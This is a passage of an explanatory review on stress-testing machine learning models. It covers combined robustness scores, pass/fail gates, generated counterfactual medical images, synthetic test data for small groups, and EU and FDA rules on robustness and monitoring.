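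The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, so equal proportional gains count equally. Going from 10% to 20% under attack helps as much as going from 40% to 80%. A zero on any one score also makes the mean zero, which would put every ordinarily trained image classifier with 0% robust accuracy at the bottom, however high its other three scores were.

*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) uses a geometric mean to evaluate programs that predict where nearby road users will move. The mean penalises programs that do well on familiar traffic but badly on unfamiliar traffic. The paper then reports two scores. "Quality" compares a program's errors with those of a simple baseline that ignores the map and the other road users. "Stability" compares them with the same program's errors when the training and test data come from a random split.

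Quality and stability are scored separately because a weak model's performance may drop little under shift if it was already poor. In a test that removed irrelevant road users from the most crowded scenes, the baseline came second for stability (0.95), although it was by far the worst predictor. Among the models tested, MTR had the best stability (0.99) and Wayformer had the best quality (3.10).

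### QUBA

Averages get harder to justify when the scores have different units. Hesse and colleagues, who measured nine properties of 326 image classifiers, had to combine accuracies with calibration errors that were often below 0.01 and parameter counts in the millions. They considered ranking the models on each property and averaging the ranks, but ranks ignore how far apart two models are, and they change whenever somebody adds a model to the list. Their QUBA score ("Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy") uses standard deviations instead:

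$$\mathrm{QUBA} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i\,\frac{s_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the model's score on property $i$, $w_i$ is a weight, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation across the collection, leaving out the top and bottom 10% of models. Calibration error and model size count negatively. A score of 1 means the model is, on average, one standard deviation better than a typical one.

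The default weights are 1/3 for each of the three kinds of robustness, 1/2 each for object focus and shape bias, and 1 for everything else. They add up to 6, so resistance to attack counts for about 6% of the total and having few parameters counts for about 17%. The top-ranked model, EVA02-B/14, scored 1.08. Among the top five, it was the most accurate and did best on corrupted and out-of-domain images, but it kept only 21% of its accuracy under attack, the lowest share of the five.

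Standardising also determines how much a point on one probe counts relative to a point on another. Suppose that, across the reference models, accuracy under attack has a standard deviation of 20 points and clean accuracy has one of 5. Model B's 34-point lead over model A under attack then counts as 1.7 standard deviations, while A's 12-point lead on clean images counts as 2.4. A buyer worried about attacks would be unlikely to accept a score that gives A's lead more weight.

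Hesse and colleagues recalculated the means and standard deviations from five random sets of 100 models, and the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.97. The reference values are therefore stable, at least within this collection. The check doesn't test the choice of weights, which users can change to suit their needs.

### Does the average represent its parts?

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, keep the average but add a measure of how well it represents the parts of a benchmark. They call it HARMONY. A program first divides the questions into $k$ clusters, putting together those on which the model makes similar predictions. Each cluster has a share $w_i$ of the questions and an accuracy $A_i$, and $\mu$ is the overall accuracy. HARMONY is then

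$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i \propto w_i \exp\!\left(-\Big(\frac{A_i - \mu}{b}\Big)^2\right)$$

The values $p_i$ add up to 1, and $b$ sets how quickly a cluster loses influence as its accuracy moves away from the average. $H$ is 1 if the clusters are equally large and equally accurate, and it falls toward 0 as one cluster dominates.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied this to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 language models. They also removed some of the over-represented questions. Accuracy hardly changed on benchmarks with high HARMONY, such as the reading test BoolQ, but often changed significantly on those with low HARMONY, such as PubMedQA, which covers medical research. They removed more questions when HARMONY was lower, which may explain some of the difference.

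HARMONY can be low even when the average describes every cluster perfectly. If a model is equally accurate on four clusters, but one holds 85% of the questions and the others 5% each, $H$ is 0.42. The measure also mostly ignores the size of the differences in accuracy, because $b$ grows with the typical spread of the accuracies. Four equally sized clusters at 62%, 64%, 66% and 68% give $H = 0.93$, and so do clusters at 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues intended the measure to describe the pattern of the variation and not its size, so a tester should also report the accuracy gap between clusters.

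### Gates

A gate is a minimum that a model must reach, whatever its other scores. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses three gates for steering methods, which change a language model's behaviour by adding numbers to its internal activity. The method must produce the intended behaviour on ordinary prompts, leave the model's other abilities largely intact, and keep working under stress. The thresholds come from separate development data, and the strength of the steering stays fixed throughout, so nobody can adjust it for a particular stress test. The last gate is based on the worst stress condition, and several methods failed it even though they kept most of their effect on average.

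Gates fit the idea of a contract well, but they are sensitive to noise. A model whose true accuracy on a group is 66% will miss a 65% requirement more than a third of the time when tested on 100 people from that group. A tester can put the burden of proof on the developer by requiring the whole confidence interval to lie above the threshold. Model A's 70% on its worst group, measured on 83 examples, would then fail because the interval extends down to about 60%. At the same accuracy, it would need about 323 examples to pass.

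### Tests written by the people affected

The developer usually chooses the gates. *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* (Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) proposes that anyone with an interest in a system should be able to write a test for it, including activists, journalists and the people it makes decisions about. Each person supplies a set of real examples and a passing score. The system counts as fair only with respect to a given collection of tests, and only if it passes all of them.

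A test can contain a single example. Lopez-Paz and colleagues argue that labelling one photograph of a person as non-human is enough to make a system unacceptable, although the error would barely affect an average. Such a test needs no margin of error because it doesn't estimate a rate. But requiring a model to pass a large number of these tests is very demanding. A model with a 99.9% chance of passing each of 1,000 independent tests has only a 37% chance of passing them all.

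Test writers may keep their examples private and return only "pass" or "fail", which stops the developer from training on them but makes faults harder to fix. The proposal includes digital signatures that tie each prediction to one version of the model, to prevent a developer from quietly replacing the model after a complaint. An independent expert would still have to check that the developer signed with the right version.

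Lopez-Paz and colleagues exclude adversarial examples from their proposal because a hostile tester could use them to make almost any system fail. A combined test would therefore need a separate adversarial attack with an agreed threat model.

### One number or a full profile?

Lopez-Paz and colleagues deliberately refuse to merge the results into one fairness score. They think the problems found by different people's tests are hard to compare, and that a single number would cut short the discussion that should follow a failure. For example, someone choosing between A and B needs to know whether anyone is likely to attack the system, which no formula can work out from the eight accuracies.

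The reasons for using one number are mostly practical. A developer may have thousands of candidate models, as Lum and colleagues note, and can't study a bar chart for each. Uzunoğlu and colleagues argue that a list of accuracies doesn't allow a straightforward comparison. A person who picks a model by looking at 120 cells also weights them, but without writing the weights down. A formula fixed in advance makes it harder to advertise whichever cells turned out well.

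These arguments support using a single number to rank models, but not to decide whether one is acceptable. It seems best to first set minimum requirements for the few things that strength elsewhere can't offset, and then rank only the models that meet them. If the contract requires 65% on the worst group, only A passes, and if it requires 40% under attack, only B does. If it requires both, the buyer needs a third model. The tester should still publish the full grid with the number of examples in each cell, and preferably the result for every example, so that people who prefer other weights or groups can redo the calculation.

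## Does passing a stress test predict good performance in use?

A requirement such as "at least 65% on the worst group" protects people only if the test score resembles the model's performance in use. A stress test can be valid in one respect but not in another. Suppose two models lose 3 and 5 points in a test, then 9 and 15 points at a new hospital. The test correctly predicted that both models would get worse and which would lose more, but the losses were three times as large as a buyer would have expected from the test.

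A tester can check whether a stress test predicts performance in use by comparing models' results on the test with their results on real shifted data. In one such comparison on photographs, robustness to artificial corruptions was a poor predictor of robustness to newly collected images. More realistic artificial data might predict it better.

### Changing the scanner in an X-ray

Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, use a generative model (a network that produces images) to estimate what a patient's X-ray would have looked like on a different scanner. The method has four steps:

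1. Train the generative model on images labelled with the scanner type and, for chest X-rays, the patient's recorded sex. It needs no disease labels.
2. For each test image $x$ with attributes $a$, infer a list of numbers $z$ that captures what the attributes leave unexplained, mainly the patient's anatomy.
3. Change the attributes to $a'$ and produce a new image $\hat{x} = g(z, a')$ from the same $z$.
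4. Run the classifier on the new images and compare its score with its score on the originals.

To check the results, the team trained pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays from one manufacturer's scanners (Philips or IDC), or from one sex, and tested them on real images from the other. They also combined the two changes, for example by training on Philips scans of men and testing on IDC scans of women. The real test sets had matching age groups and pneumonia rates, so those differences can't explain the results. In a second experiment, models assessed breast density in mammograms from three scanners that weren't in the training data. Both experiments used three network architectures, each trained with three random seeds.

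The table shows the average error in predicting the change in performance, in points on a 100-point scale. Performance means average precision for chest X-rays (higher when the model ranks sick patients near the top) and AUC for mammograms. For comparison, the third column gives the smallest error on each shift from any of five simple edits: gamma, contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur.

| Real shift | Error with generated images | Smallest error with a simple edit | Direction right with generated images |
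|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, two directions | 1.3, 1.1 | 1.8, 1.7 | 83% |
| Chest scanner, two directions | 1.7, 3.2 | 4.1, 3.1 | 100% |
| Sex and scanner, four combinations | 0.3, 0.8, 0.9, 3.2 | 1.6, 1.1, 1.3, 8.3 | 100% |
| Mammography scanner, three scanners | 3.1, 0.7, 0.3 | 3.3, 0.4, 1.3 | 96% |

The generated images gave the smallest error in nine of the eleven cases. The comparison gave the simple edits an advantage, because the best of the five varied from shift to shift and a tester wouldn't know in advance which to use.

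Switching chest scanners in one direction improved performance. The generated images reproduced this improvement, but the simple edits did not, probably because distorting an image rarely makes it easier to classify. Developers also often vary brightness and contrast during training, so a model may cope with these edits and still fail on a new scanner. On the mammograms, performance barely fell under the simple edits but fell substantially on the real scanners.

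The evidence on the size of the losses is weaker. Each simple edit was tested at only one strength, and a stronger version might have given a closer estimate. The generated mammograms also underestimated the loss, especially on the Senograph 2000D scanner, where their error was 3.1 points, compared with 3.3 for the best simple edit.

### Does the test choose the right model?

For the chest scanners, the predicted and real changes had a correlation of 0.93, but this doesn't show that the test can rank similar models. Kendall's $\tau$ is a better measure of that. It is 1 if the predicted and real changes put every pair of results in the same order, and about 0 if they do so for half the pairs. Stammel and colleagues report a $\tau$ of 0.49 for the scanner shift.

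The 18 classifiers form 153 pairs. Nine classifiers were trained on each manufacturer's images, so 81 pairs contain one from each group. Suppose every model in one group got worse and every model in the other got better. A test that predicted only the direction of each model's change would order all 81 of those pairs correctly. If it guessed the order of the other 72, $\tau$ would average $81/153 = 0.53$, slightly higher than the reported value. The scanner result is therefore compatible with a test that can't rank models trained on the same images better than chance.

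The results for sex ($\tau = 0.70$) and for both changes together (0.83) are more encouraging. A test that ordered the training groups perfectly and guessed within them would average 0.53 and 0.77, so these tests contained some information about individual models. Simple edits reached at most 0.36 and 0.43. For a hospital choosing between two similar products, a small difference on generated images is still weak evidence.

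### What goes wrong with a bad generator

A generative model used to create test images can make a classifier look worse than it is by blurring the signs of disease, or better than it is by leaving out a fault of the real scanner. It can also change something the tester meant to hold fixed. For example, if a hospital sends its sickest patients to one scanner, the generative model might learn that images from that scanner contain more signs of illness, and add those signs when it simulates that scanner on a healthy patient's X-ray. The image would still be labeled "healthy", so a classifier that detected the signs would be marked wrong for a reasonable answer.

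Stammel and colleagues assume that scanner type and sex affect the image separately and don't influence each other. They warn that changing "sex" may also change related features, such as how staff took the image, so the result doesn't isolate a biological effect. They leave radiologist review of the generated images to future work.

Training the generative model also required images from the target scanners. The tester doesn't need disease labels for those images, but the method can't predict performance on a scanner that is missing from that training data.

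### Synthetic patients for small groups

*Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues, 2023) introduces 3S Testing, a similar approach for tabular data, designed for groups with too few real test examples. In a census dataset, for instance, the test set had only two Black people aged 65 to 80. The method trains a generative model on the whole test set, uses it to produce many artificial people from the small group, and measures the classifier's accuracy on them.

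The artificial people contain no new information about the group, but the method can help because the generative model learns relations from everyone, such as how education relates to income, and applies them to the small group. Like pooling group scores, this can hide a weakness if the group is unusual in a way that its few examples don't reveal.

Across five medical and financial datasets, van Breugel and colleagues compared the estimates with accuracy on a much larger set of real data. For groups defined by two attributes, the average error was 11.9 points with synthetic data and 20.3 with the small real test set. Synthetic data clearly reduced the error, but 12 points is still too large for most decisions about whether to release a model.

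The appendix to their paper shows how much the error in estimated accuracy depends on the generative model. The table gives this error, in points, for five racial groups in the census data. The researchers chose CTGAN, and the other two models are common alternatives.

| Group's share of the data | CTGAN | Normalizing flow | TVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 0.3 | 16.3 | 25.9 |
| 9% | 17.6 | 26.4 | 35.4 |
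| 3% | 3.0 | 20.5 | 24.1 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 27.1 | 33.0 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 26.0 | 37.7 |

CTGAN did very well on the three smallest groups, but its error for the second-largest group was 17.6 points. A real test set of about 2,100 people, the size used for this dataset, would include about 190 from that group and give a margin of error of at most seven points, so the tester would have done better with the real data. Checking the generative model on the largest group would not have revealed the problem, because its error there was 0.3 points.

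Some groups are too small even for this method. When a group had fewer than ten real examples, estimates from several separately trained generative models varied so much that the uncertainty ranges were 10 to 20 points wide. Van Breugel and colleagues advise collecting more data in that case.

### From American to British patients

3S Testing can also simulate a distribution shift. The tester chooses a new distribution for some features, such as age, and the generative model fills in the rest. This assumes that the relation between the chosen features and everything else stays the same.

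In most of its shift experiments, the team created the reference data by reweighting real records under this same assumption. Average errors were small, at 2.0 to 5.6 points, but those experiments could only show that the method works when its assumption holds.

A test on prostate cancer patients is more informative because the shift was real. The researchers trained models on American records to predict death, then estimated their accuracy on British patients from the distributions of up to four features: age, a blood test called PSA, treatment and cancer stage. Across seven types of model, the estimates had an average error of 2.3 points. Assuming the same accuracy as in the United States gave an error of 25.8 points. The estimates from synthetic data also ranked the models correctly.

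This is strong evidence for one transfer between two countries. But the estimate was clearly further off when age was the only known feature, because British and American patients of the same age still differed in other ways. The researchers also selected patients so that half of each dataset had died, although about 94% of the original American patients survived, so the accuracies don't describe performance on an ordinary mix of patients.

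### Failures that nobody thought of

Every kind of stress test depends on an assumption about which conditions matter. The *Appendix* lists several of these assumptions. ImageNet-C relies on artificial corruptions resembling real ones, WILDS on its datasets covering enough real uses, and CheckList on the tester knowing in advance which situations to test. Tests that use generated images have the same limit as CheckList, because the tester must specify which attribute to change. A test that changes only the scanner and the patient's sex would not have exposed the weakness on patients without a chest drain, although slice discovery could have.

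### Training towards the test

Developers can prepare a model for a published test. Honest preparation, such as adding blurred images to the training data, may improve the model's handling of blur but not of new scanners. A developer could also train on images from the same generative model that the tester uses. The classifier might then learn that generator's peculiarities, and its score would predict performance on real scanners less accurately. In the worst case, the developer trains on the test questions, as researchers did deliberately with the "cheating" language models described earlier.

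This does more harm in some cases than in others, and one way to find out how much is to test the models again with new images or attacks. The models ranked almost the same on the new ImageNet photographs, but new attacks showed that some RobustBench scores were too high.

A renewed test may be harder or easier than the old one. Running older models on both versions helps show whether a lower score comes from a harder test or a worse model.

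If the test is kept private, developers can't train on its examples, but they can still choose models by their scores. Suppose a developer submits 100 models, each with a true accuracy of 90%, to a private test with 1,000 examples. If the models' errors are independent, the highest score will average about 92.4%, although no model is better than the others. Models usually share many errors, which makes the effect smaller. A limit on submissions, or a second private set for the final choice, would reduce it further.

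### After release

Even a valid test reflects only the conditions at the time of testing. A hospital may later buy a new scanner, treat different patients or change how doctors record a diagnosis. Monitoring the model in use can show whether such changes affect its performance, but this can be slow when the medical condition is rare.

In the study by Stammel and colleagues, about 2% of the chest X-rays from Philips scanners showed pneumonia. Suppose a model that normally finds 90% of pneumonia cases starts finding only 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, a hospital would need about 85 confirmed cases, or roughly 4,250 patients at that 2% rate. At 100 chest X-rays a day, this would take about six weeks, or more than a year for a group that makes up a tenth of patients. The hospital would also need a reliable diagnosis for patients the model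 classified as healthy, since these include the cases it missed.

Several methods are designed to estimate accuracy without waiting for labels, for example from changes in the model's confidence. Van Breugel and colleagues tried three of them on the British cancer patients. Their average errors were 20.1, 21.5 and 24.9 points, only slightly better than the 25.8 points from assuming that nothing had changed. The researchers suggest that these methods suit neural networks better than the other types of model they tested. Errors were smaller on the one neural network, at 11.6 to 14.0 points, but still too large for the estimates to be a good substitute for checking real outcomes in this test.

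The X-ray and cancer studies both used archived data, so neither measured how a stress-tested model performed in use. This matters because people react to a model's answers. If a warning leads a doctor to treat a patient early, the predicted illness may never develop, and the correct warning will look like a false alarm. Doctors may also catch some of the model's errors, or trust it and miss cases they would otherwise have found. A direct study would record the stress test results before release, keep the model fixed, and compare those results with confirmed outcomes and doctors' decisions.

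### What the European rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores people's credit or helps control a surgical robot. The main provision on robustness is *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission. Its demands correspond only partly to the three probes:

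| Probe | What Article 15 requires |
|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and perform consistently throughout their life |
| Subgroups | Nothing on accuracy by group |
| Adversarial inputs | Measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes, "where appropriate" |

The distribution shift requirement is the least clear. A new hospital with different patients is not a fault, so a developer could argue that resilience to faults doesn't require testing there. The duty to perform consistently throughout the system's life is a better basis for requiring that test. Article 15 also requires developers to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but it sets no minimum and leaves how to measure accuracy to future benchmarks. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) also find legal problems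 and shortcomings in these provisions in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

Subgroups matter under a different part of the law, Article 10, which requires developers of high-risk systems to look for harmful biases and correct them. Doing so often takes sensitive data, such as a person's ethnicity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, allows developers to use such data for this purpose under strict conditions. One condition is that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be effective. The accuracy of synthetic-data methods like 3S Testing therefore has some legal importance. 3S Testing still needs sensitive data, though, because its generative model has to learn from real records that identify the group.

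The same regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 15, from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. According to the National Law Review, those products include medical devices. The European Union attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

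The rules cover a system put on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. New patients or new scanners don't change the design, so an older diagnostic model could face serious distribution shift and still not be covered. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

The AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. The amendment dropped a planned compulsory monitoring template. The Commission must instead publish guidance, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

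### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers testing and monitoring together in its January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The draft's recommendations, which are not binding, are meant to support the management of a device over its whole life, from design to maintenance. They include advice on what manufacturers should submit before they can sell a device.

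The FDA warns that a device's performance may degrade in real use and says manufacturers should generally have a plan to detect and respond to this, according to passages quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. A combined stress test could make that plan more specific. If a device lost ten points on images from one scanner before release, the manufacturer could collect confirmed diagnoses from that scanner first and would need fewer patients to find out whether the loss was real.
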